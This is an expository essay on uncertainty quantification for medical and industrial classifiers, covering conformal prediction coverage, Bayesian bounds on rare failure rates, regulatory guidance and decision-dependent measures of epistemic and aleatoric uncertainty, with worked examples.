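The proof does not require the probabilities to be good. If the classifier's scores were random noise, each of the three classes would enter the set 90% of the time, and the average set would contain 2.7 classes. Coverage would still be 90%, but a doctor would learn nothing from the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the score determines whether the sets are useful.

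Developers can also take the scores from a Bayesian mean prediction. If that prediction ranks the classes better than an ordinary softmax does, the prediction sets will tend to be smaller at the same coverage. That would be an operational reason to use the Bayesian method, though the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the method.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital has only one. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that, when no scores are tied, the true coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. It usually lies between about 88% and 92% with 999 calibration cases, and between roughly 83% and 95% with 99.

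### Average coverage and group coverage

Coverage of 90% can conceal large differences between patients. If it is 95% for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, the average is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$$

The group with poor coverage can be the patients who have the disease. If 5% of patients are ill and all their prediction sets omit the disease, overall coverage is still 90% as long as coverage among healthy patients is about 94.7%.

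A two-class program that passes uncertain scans to a radiologist is also less reliable on the remaining scans than its overall error rate suggests. Suppose 10% of its prediction sets miss the true class, 40% contain both "disease" and "no disease", and the other 60% contain a single class. The two-class sets can't be wrong, so all the misses fall among the single-class sets, and one in six of those is wrong. A hospital that acts on the single-class sets and expects them to be right 90% of the time will find that they are right only about 83% of the time.

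In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked how close a method can come to guaranteeing coverage for each patient separately. They credit Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, with showing that the full guarantee is unattainable in any useful form. Without assumptions about the population, a method that predicts a numerical outcome can guarantee correct coverage for every input only if its intervals have infinite expected length, except at inputs that each occur with positive probability.

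The same reasoning works for classes. Suppose a method omits "disease" more than 10% of the time for some tiny group of scans, too rare to appear in the calibration data. The tester can't rule out that everyone in that group is ill, in which case coverage for the group is below 90%. To guarantee 90% coverage for such groups in every possible population, the method has to include every class at least 90% of the time on nearly every scan. A method that ignored the scan and included each class at random 90% of the time would meet the same requirement.

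Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients. A developer can meet it by requiring 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its patients. But the intervals will be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can make them substantially narrower if the guarantee has to hold for all such groups and all populations.

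The solution is to name the groups in advance, as with multicalibration, or to assume something about the population. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several such compromises, including a method that assumes the scores follow a mixture distribution. If the groups don't overlap, a hospital can calibrate each one separately, but it then needs a calibration set for each. These results limit both sides of the dispute. A Bayesian can give each patient a probability, but that probability depends on the assumptions that the guarantee was meant to avoid.

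### Bounding the rate of serious failures

Coverage of 90% is far too low for some failures. Suppose a hospital will release a classifier only if it clears a dangerous scan by mistake less than once in 1,000 cases. A tester runs it on 3,000 independent cases and finds no such error. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which so clean a record would have a probability of only 5%:

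$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0998\%$$

If a classifier has no failures in testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of test cases. To bound the rate at one in a million, the tester would need about three million cases without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 cases would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

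A Bayesian tester can start with a uniform prior on the failure rate $p$. After 3,000 successes and no failures, the posterior puts 95% of its weight below the value at which $(1-p)^{3001} = 0.05$, which is about 0.0998%. Someone with that prior should therefore be 95% confident that this classifier's failure rate is below 0.0998%. The non-Bayesian bound is about the same, but it only comes with the assurance that the procedure used to calculate it rarely gives a figure below the true rate.

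The posterior also answers a question that matters more to the hospital, namely how likely the classifier is to get through its next $m$ cases without failing. After $n$ successes, the uniform prior gives

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } m) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

With $n$ and $m$ both equal to 3,000, this is about one half, which is much less reassuring than "under 0.1%".

As in the assessment of autonomous-vehicle software, the Bayesian inference here is about the failure rate, so the classifier's own probabilities need not be Bayesian.

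The cases must be independent. If the 3,000 scans come from 300 patients, ten each, and the classifier fails on either all or none of a patient's scans, the test contains only 300 independent trials. The bound rises to about 1%, ten times the original.

### Priors for rare failures

When failures are rare, there may be too little test data to outweigh the prior. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian inference to a network that sorts X-rays of welds into "no anomaly", "cracking", "porosity" and "lack of penetration". For each true condition, it uses a uniform prior over the ways the network might divide its answers among the four categories. On 246 test images, the network passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound, but recognised all 60 welds that lacked penetration.

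Such a prior is less neutral than it looks. Three of the four possible answers for a given weld are wrong, so the expected error rate under this prior is 75% before the test. After 60 correct answers out of 60, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 9.7%, compared with 4.8% under a uniform prior on the error rate itself.

The choice also affects expected costs. Under their prior, the network has an expected 1 in 64 chance of passing a weld that lacks penetration as sound, although it missed none of the 60 in the test. Under their assumptions, the resulting failure costs about £97,500 on average, so this possibility adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each such weld. A manual inspection costs £350. The test alone can't show whether £1,500 is sensible caution or far too much.

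Di Francesco and colleagues compared three ways to inspect welds: full automation, an inspector assumed to be perfect, and a hybrid in which an inspector checks the welds that the network marks as cracked or lacking penetration. If porosity were the only defect, the hybrid would be best when more than 82.4% of welds were sound. If cracking were the only defect, the threshold would be 87.2%. Deciding whether to release a classifier therefore requires an estimate of how common each defect will be in use, even if the classifier's error rate is well measured.

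*Conservative Bayesian inference*, also used in the autonomous-vehicle assessment, searches for a least favourable prior without requiring assessors to specify a full one. As Salako explains, they commit to only part of the prior, and the search covers every prior that agrees with that part.

Suppose an assessor has confidence $\theta$, from the way the developers built the classifier, that its failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The hospital wants to know whether the rate is at most $b$, a looser bound. The least favourable prior puts weight $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ cases without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the looser bound is at least

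$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The table gives the results for $\varepsilon$ = 0.01%, $b$ = 0.1% and 3,000 cases.

| Prior confidence in a rate of 0.01% or less | Guaranteed confidence in 0.1% or less after the test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

If the assessor can say only that the rate has a 50% chance of being at most 0.1%, the guaranteed confidence in that bound stays at 50% however long the test runs. This is because the least favourable prior puts half its weight at 0.1% and the other half just above it, and no realistic test can tell those two rates apart.

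The method protects against arbitrary details of the prior, but not against an assessor who is too confident about $\theta$. The assessor must support that number with evidence about how the developers worked, or with experience of similar systems. This is a fully Bayesian judgement, and very rare failures are hard to assess through operational testing without something like it.

### What people do with the outputs

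A classifier that meets its criteria can still lead to poor decisions if people misread its output. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a prediction set doesn't rank its members, so the user must decide how to interpret it. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is healthy with probability 1/2, has viral pneumonia with probability 1/3 and has bacterial pneumonia with probability 1/6. A program with 95% coverage then returns the set "viral, bacterial". The paper describes more than one strategy the doctor could use to revise these probabilities.

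| Strategy | Healthy | Viral | Bacterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the set 95% and keep earlier proportions | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Treat all members of the set as equally likely | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first strategy only resembles a Bayesian update, because the 95% is an average over all sets and may be quite wrong for this one. A true update would use how often each diagnosis occurs when the program returns this particular set. Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers sometimes make the same mistake by describing conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

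A cautious doctor might avoid probabilities and choose the treatment with the least bad worst-case result across the diagnoses in the prediction set. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that this rule is optimal for a risk-averse person who knows only the set and its coverage. A doctor who wants the best average result has no comparable rule.

The evidence on real users is thin. In one image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants chose an answer and then checked whether it was in the prediction set, while others used the set to narrow the options. Clinicians in another study said they would use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. The measured benefits over simpler displays were small. Even on unfamiliar images, where sets helped most, accuracy was only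 four percentage points higher than with a list of the top classes and their softmax scores.

In a post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, Jessica Hullman argues that a calibrated probability is easier to act on only for someone who knows nothing else about the case. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients a 0.2 probability of disease, and 20 of them are ill. The doctor also knows that 25 of the patients have been losing weight, which the program doesn't take into account. If 15 of those 25 are ill, their rate is 60%, and the rate among the others is about 7%. A doctor who acted on 0.2 for everyone would do worse than one who also considered the weight loss. Hospitals often keep a doctor in charge because they expect doctors to have this kind of extra knowledge, so testing the program alone doesn't measure what the hospitals care about.

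She adds that doctors may have to defend individual decisions, for example against a negligence charge. Good calibration over thousands of patients helps little with this, since two equally calibrated programs can give the same patient very different probabilities.

To find out whether a classifier improves care, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without it. Grote and colleagues regard randomised trials as the ideal, although such trials raise methodological difficulties that drug trials don't. One commenter on Hullman's post mentioned a trial in which a sepsis warning system cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3 and reduced mortality very slightly. By the first premise of the operational argument, results like these should count for more than calibration error, but they are much harder to obtain.

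### Rules and official guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. These requirements are operational, and the article does not mention Bayesian methods or epistemic uncertainty. It also does not specify what level is appropriate.

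British safety regulation uses a comparative standard. Operators must keep reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit, so that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". Di Francesco and colleagues, whose paper takes its title from this principle, argue that a company should judge a classifier in the same way, by comparing its expected harm with that of current practice. They also describe the rules that the UK introduced for banks' models after the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them, and monitor their performance. As the paper summarises them, these rules don't prescribe any theory of probability.

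*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) calls a prediction incomplete without a quantitative statement of its quality, since a clinician who sees only that a reading is above the treatment limit can't tell whether the patient's true value is almost certainly above it or only slightly more likely than not to be. The guide is for makers and users of devices that measure blood flow with light, such as smartwatches. It comes from an EU-funded research project and has no legal force.

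The guide covers methods built into the model as well as conformal prediction and recalibration, which work with any model. Whichever method a manufacturer uses, Harris and colleagues want evidence that the stated uncertainty is reliable. In their example, a clinician starts drug treatment because an interval with a stated 95% probability lies wholly above the limit. If the real probability is 80%, the risk of unnecessary treatment is higher than the device reports.

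## Decisions that depend on the kind of uncertainty

Suppose a doctor uses a classifier's output to decide whether to treat a patient or send them home. Treatment has a loss of 1 and prevents all further harm from the disease, while sending an ill patient home has a loss of 5. The doctor may need the spread of the predictions as well as their mean, depending on what other choices are available.

### One decision with fixed losses

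Let $Q$ be the true probability of disease, which the doctor doesn't know, and let $m$ be the mean prediction. If an action $a$ has loss $L(a,1)$ for an ill patient and $L(a,0)$ for a healthy one, its expected loss under the second-order prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q\,L(a,1)+(1-Q)\,L(a,0)\big]=m\,L(a,1)+(1-m)\,L(a,0)$$

The expression in brackets is linear in $Q$, so its average depends only on the mean of $Q$. Two second-order predictions with the same mean therefore give every action the same expected loss, so they lead to the same choice. Here, treatment has a loss of 1 and sending the patient home has an expected loss of $5m$, so the doctor should treat whenever $m$ is above 0.2, regardless of the spread.

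*Safe Probability* (2016) makes a similar point about models in general. Someone predicting one fixed quantity from another needs only the conditional distribution of the first given the second, and can leave the rest of the model undefined.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound on the expected reward lost by acting on an inaccurate mean prediction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the approximate prediction from the exact posterior's prediction. With $d = 0.005$, the loss is at most 0.1, even if the approximation gets the spread completely wrong. The loss is measured relative to acting on the exact posterior, so the bound gives little assurance if that posterior is poor.

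The proof assumes that the doctor minimises expected loss. A doctor who guards against the worst plausible case also looks at the spread of $Q$. If $Q$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3, its mean is 0.15 and sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.75, which is less than the loss from treating. But if $Q$ is 0.3, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 1.5, so the cautious doctor treats.

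The proof also assumes that the mean prediction is the doctor's actual belief. If the spread helps predict errors after accounting for the mean, Hoarau's theorem implies that the mean is faulty, and the doctor should correct it before applying the 0.2 threshold.

### When it pays to learn more

Now suppose the doctor can find out the true probability before deciding, for instance by waiting until the developer has collected many more labelled scans of this type. Compare two beliefs about $Q$ that both have a mean of 0.3. The settled belief puts all its probability on 0.3, while the split belief puts one third on 0.9 and two thirds on 0.

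| Belief | Expected loss, acting now | Expected loss, learning $Q$ first | Value of learning $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled: $Q$ is 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Split: $Q$ is 0.9 or 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A doctor with the split belief who learned $Q$ would treat if it was 0.9 and send the patient home if it was 0. The expected loss would then be 1/3, so learning $Q$ is worth up to 2/3 of the cost of a treatment.

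A biopsy that shows whether a patient has the disease is worth the same under both beliefs. The doctor would treat only the 30% of patients who are ill, which would reduce the expected loss by 0.7, to 0.3. The spread therefore matters when a hospital is deciding whether to collect more training data or improve the classifier, but not when it is deciding whether to order a definitive test.

A wide spread doesn't always make information valuable. If $Q$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the doctor will treat in either case and gains nothing by learning which it is. If $Q$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, learning which it is lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.75. Yet the variance is four times as large in the first case (0.04 against 0.01), and the mutual information is about three times as large (0.15 bits against 0.05). Neither measure takes account of the treatment threshold, which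 lies between the two values only in the second case.

Information is also worth nothing to someone who already has it, however well it performs in tests. Hullman and colleagues apply this to conformal prediction sets. A decision-maker who knew the joint distribution of features and outcomes could calculate the probability of each diagnosis directly, so a prediction set would add nothing.

### Errors that occur together

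The spread also matters when a decision depends on several cases at once. Suppose a classifier is known to be wrong on half the scans of a certain type. If its errors are independent, it will get two such scans wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose instead that its error rate on these scans is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the hospital considers the two equally likely. The chance of an error on any one scan is still 0.5, but the chance of two errors is

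$$\frac{0.1^2+0.9^2}{2}=0.41$$

As with paired labels, the probability of two errors is $m^2+\mathrm{Var}(Q)$, where $Q$ is now the unknown error rate. Uncertainty about a shared rate therefore appears as correlated errors across cases, much as misjudging a batch of steel affects every beam made from it.

A tester can observe such correlations by testing the classifier on many types of scan, say 1,000, with two patients for each type. If every error rate is 0.5, the classifier will get both patients wrong for about 250 types. If half the rates are 0.1 and half are 0.9, it will get both wrong for about 410. As with any matching of patients, the tester has to assume that patients grouped under one type share an error rate. A single type of scan isn't enough, since it has only one error rate.

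This might matter to a hospital deciding how much backup to arrange. Suppose ten such scans arrive on the first day and the radiologists can correct up to seven errors. The expected number of errors is five under both beliefs, but the chance of eight or more is about 5% if the error rate is known to be 0.5 and about 46% if the rate is unknown.

Joint predictions also determine how quickly to learn. After one error, a hospital that knows the error rate is 0.5 still expects an error on the next scan with probability 0.5, but the hospital that doesn't know the rate should raise its probability to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Wen and colleagues proved more generally that a program that updates itself one case at a time can keep its single-case predictions close to the best possible only if it retains nearly all the information in past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes.

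They also show that the best next action can depend on the joint prediction. In a medical version of their example, an old drug helps half of all patients, and a new drug helps either everyone or no one, with equal probability. Each drug has a 0.5 chance of helping the next patient. With 100 patients to treat in turn, always giving the old drug helps 50 on average. Trying the new drug first, and switching to the old one if it fails, helps about 75 on average. A program that stores only the two probabilities of 0.5 can't compute this advantage.

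The same reasoning applies to actions taken at the same time. In another example from the same paper, a service recommends two films to a user who could be one of two types. Film 1 appeals only to one type and film 2 only to the other, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing an unknown user. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance. Recommending films 3 and 4 because they have the best individual chances leaves a risk of more than 10% that the user likes neither, while films 1 and 2 together are almost certain to include one the user likes.

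### Scoring joint predictions

A tester can score a joint prediction by its log loss on a batch of labels. In the example with error rates of 0.1 and 0.9, a predictor that treats the errors as independent gives every pair of results a probability of 0.25, so its loss is always 2 bits. A predictor with the correct spread gives 0.41 to two errors, 0.41 to two correct answers and 0.09 to each mixed result, and its average loss is about 1.68 bits. Both predictors have a loss of 1 bit on single cases. Joint log loss therefore rewards a correct spread, which no loss on single labels can do, and it needs only ordinary labels.

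*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of score to compare methods on artificial classification problems. A randomly generated neural network set the true class probabilities for points in a plane, and each method trained on between 1 and 1,000 labelled points. The losses in the table are KL divergences from the true probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss, one case | Loss, ten cases |
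|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods are almost indistinguishable by accuracy, calibration and single-case loss. On batches of ten cases, ordinary ensembles and dropout did barely better than a single network. Langevin sampling, which draws weights approximately from the posterior, did much better. So did an ensemble method that adds a fixed random function to each member, which keeps the members from agreeing where data are scarce. A developer who chose by calibration error would have picked the single network.

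Osband and colleagues then tested most of the methods on repeated choices among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. They left out Langevin sampling because it would have needed several orders of magnitude more computation. Over 50,000 steps, methods with better joint scores lost much less reward, while single-case scores did not correlate significantly with the amount lost.

These are good results for Bayesian methods, but the test favours them. The problems came from a known distribution over networks, so exact Bayesian inference with that distribution as the prior is optimal by construction. Real data, such as a hospital's patients, don't come from a known prior. The tested networks' architecture also matched the generator's, and the researchers had tuned each method partly on its joint score. The ranking by joint score still held when they changed the generator's size and activation function.

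It is less clear how much joint scores add on real data. A 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, quoted by Wen and colleagues, found that in practice joint likelihood scores contained little information beyond single-case scores. Wen and colleagues reply that their theorems show the joint scores are what guarantee good decisions. Both could be right. Ten patients picked at random may have little in common, so their joint score will be close to the sum of their single scores. I expect testers would learn more from batches of related cases, such as ten scans from one new machine, where a shared mistake would show up.

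### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

If the value of information depends on the decision, perhaps the measure of uncertainty should too. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue for this in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They start from a decision and its losses, and define uncertainty as the loss that someone expects from the action that looks best to them:

$$h(m)=\min_a\big[m\,L(a,1)+(1-m)\,L(a,0)\big]$$

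For the doctor, $h(m)$ is the smaller of 1 and $5m$. If the task is to state a number under squared-error loss, $h$ is the variance of the outcome, and if it is to state a probability under logarithmic loss, $h$ is the entropy. Researchers have argued about which measure is right. On this account, the choice depends on the losses, so two hospitals with different losses may need different measures.

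Under this definition, a patient in the doctor's case who is ill with probability 0.99 has the maximum uncertainty, 1, although the diagnosis is hardly in doubt. This happens because $h$ includes the loss from treatment, which even a perfectly informed doctor would incur. Subtracting that unavoidable loss leaves the smaller of $1-m$ and $4m$, which is 0.01 for this patient and highest at the threshold of 0.2. The value of information is the same with or without this subtraction.

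Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in $h$ after more data. If $p_n$ is the prediction after $n$ training cases, the expected fall from $k$ more is

$$h[p_n]-\mathbb{E}\big[h[p_{n+k}]\big]$$

Under the split belief, if all scans of this type share the same $Q$, one more labelled scan will be positive with probability 0.3. A positive label proves that $Q$ is 0.9 and leaves the expected loss at 1. A negative label lowers the mean of $Q$ to about 0.04 and the expected loss to 0.21. On average, one label reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.45, a reduction of 0.55, compared with 0.67 for unlimited data.

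This definition works for any procedure that turns data into predictions, Bayesian or not. It also requires a plan for collecting the data, because another million scans from an old machine may not reduce uncertainty about images from a new one.

The expectation is over the data the world will actually produce, which the doctor doesn't know. If $Q$ is 0.9, unlimited data will leave the expected loss at 1, so none of it is reducible. If $Q$ is 0, all of it is reducible. The doctor's estimate of 2/3 averages these two possibilities and is wrong in both. Developers face the same problem, because they must simulate future data from their current model. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce the expected loss, instead of trying to split uncertainty into permanent parts.

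The loss a model predicts can differ from the loss that follows. Suppose a classifier gives each patient in a group a 10% probability of illness, but 30% of them are ill. The doctor sends them home, expecting an average loss of 0.5 per patient, but the actual average is 1.5. Treating them would have led to a loss of 1 per patient, so acting on the wrong probability adds 0.5. This extra loss can't be calculated from the classifier's predictions alone.

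### What mutual information estimates

Mutual information, the usual epistemic score, is one attempt to estimate how far the entropy of the prediction would fall with unlimited data. Like the average entropy, it can be very inaccurate when it is based on little data.

For example, a uniform prior on a coin's bias gives 1 bit of entropy for the next toss, of which 0.28 bits is mutual information, whatever the coin's actual bias. If the coin is fair, the entropy will still be 1 bit after a million tosses. If the coin always lands heads, the entropy will fall to zero.

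Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error in simulations with a fair coin and with normally distributed data, using exact Bayesian updates and between 1 and 1,000 observations. The score's error was large with few observations and shrank as the model came to resemble the source of the data. These were easy problems in which the model was certain to converge to the truth eventually, so the error could well be larger for a real network.

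Yet mutual information works well in *active learning*, where a program chooses which cases people should label next. In Bickford Smith and colleagues' comparisons, it selected better cases than total entropy did, although total entropy tended to estimate the long-run fall more accurately. Their explanation is that mutual information also estimates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. In their simulations, it was more accurate at this short-run task, which is closer to what active learning needs. But many of the parameters may not affect the predictions that matter, and choosing cases by their expected effect on those predictions can work better.

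### Adding the truth to the risk

The need for an external check led Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, to propose a risk that includes the true probabilities. The usual risk draws labels from the real world and scores the model's prediction against them. Their *subjective risk* reverses the roles, drawing labels from the model and scoring the true probability against them. For two classes and squared error, let $h$ now be the probability given by a randomly chosen member of an ensemble, and $\bar h$ the mean prediction. The average subjective risk is

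$$\underbrace{(\bar h-Q)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(h)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[h(1-h)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

With log loss, the last two terms become the mutual information and the average entropy. Other losses produce other measures from the literature, so Alamri and colleagues treat the measures as consequences of the choice of loss, not as rival definitions.

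Suppose two networks assign a scan probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95 when the true probability is 0.3. The epistemic term is 0.0025, the aleatoric term is about 0.09, and the bias term is 0.36. The usual total includes only the first two terms, so it leaves out four fifths of the risk.

Alamri and colleagues explain clearly what the usual measures omit, but they don't provide a value for the bias term, and they acknowledge that calculating it generally requires knowing the truth. A hospital can estimate part of it by comparing mean predictions with outcomes in groups of patients, which is a calibration test.

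The reversed roles also matter under log loss. Subjective risk heavily penalises a model for giving probability to things that don't happen, an error that Alamri and colleagues compare to hallucination, but penalises it much less for ruling out things that do happen. If a network gives zero probability of disease to a group in which 30% are ill, its subjective risk is only 0.51 bits, whereas its ordinary log loss is infinite. A hospital worried about missed diseases should therefore keep the ordinary risk.

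They show that the same disagreement within an ensemble can count as either kind of uncertainty. Suppose two networks give a scan probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the hospital will install one of them but hasn't decided which, the variance between their predictions, 0.16, is epistemic and the remaining 0.09 is aleatoric. If it will install the average of the two, the resulting model predicts 0.5 and all 0.25 is aleatoric. The total risk is the same in both cases. This agrees with the single-decision proof, since a doctor who acts on the average doesn't need to know how the uncertainty is split.

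### Matching the measure to the task

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) tests whether different tasks need different uncertainty measures. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probabilities before predicting. With the doctor's losses, this is the value of 2/3 in the earlier table. With log loss it is mutual information, and with the Brier (squared-error) loss it is the variance of the predicted probabilities, summed over the classes.

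With *zero-one loss*, which counts each wrong answer as 1, the measure depends on disagreement about the most likely class. If two equally likely networks give disease probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the measure is zero because both favour disease. If they give 0.4 and 0.9, the average favours disease, but learning that 0.4 was right would change the answer and cut the error rate from 0.6 to 0.4. The probability of learning this is one half, so the measure is 0.1.

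For selective prediction, Hofman and colleagues proved that the best policy is to reject the cases with the highest expected loss. The score should therefore be total uncertainty, computed with the task's loss. They tested this with random forests on two datasets, one of forest types and one of poker hands. The table gives the average loss on accepted cases over all rejection rates, so lower is better.

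| Dataset and task loss | Total, log | Total, Brier | Total, zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest types, log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Forest types, Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Forest types, zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Poker hands, log | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| Poker hands, Brier | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.290 |
| Poker hands, zero-one | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.156 |

The matching loss was clearly best only for zero-one loss on forest types. In the other cases, it tied with another measure or led by less than the variation between runs. With two classes, all three measures would rank cases by how close the mean is to 0.5, so it would not matter which one was used.

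The evidence for using total uncertainty is stronger. Under zero-one loss on poker hands, ranking cases by total uncertainty gave 0.156, compared with 0.193 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.236 for aleatoric uncertainty. On forest types, the figures were 0.204, 0.233 and 0.225, in the same order. A developer who rejects cases by epistemic uncertainty alone would therefore accept more errors than one who uses total uncertainty.

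For novelty detection, Hofman and colleagues compared only the epistemic measures. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all 23 combinations of training data, new images and method, though often by very little.

| Training images, new images and method | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers, ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
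| ImageNet, house numbers, dropout | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |
| ImageNet, house numbers, Laplace | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 |

The comparison left out aleatoric measures and separate detectors, so these results don't show that mutual information is the best score for spotting unfamiliar images. In the 2022 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, aleatoric uncertainty usually did better than mutual information at detecting new classes. Hofman and colleagues also warn that the result may depend on the type of unfamiliar image.

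The active learning experiments used six image datasets, including handwritten digits and medical images. For the digits, the program started with 100 labelled images and requested 100 more in each of 50 rounds. The learning curves show that epistemic uncertainty under zero-one loss gave the lowest error for a given number of labels, but there is no table of values. The proposed explanation is that a label is most informative when plausible models predict different answers.

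This fits the general argument because they measured success by zero-one loss, but it doesn't make zero-one loss right for the doctor. Suppose two equally plausible models assign a scan disease probabilities of 0.05 and 0.45. Both probabilities are below one half, so the zero-one measure is zero and the program would not request a label. But the doctor's threshold for treatment is 0.2, so the patient should be treated under one model and not the other. With the doctor's losses, learning which model is right would reduce the expected loss by 0.375, more than a third of the loss assigned to a treatment.
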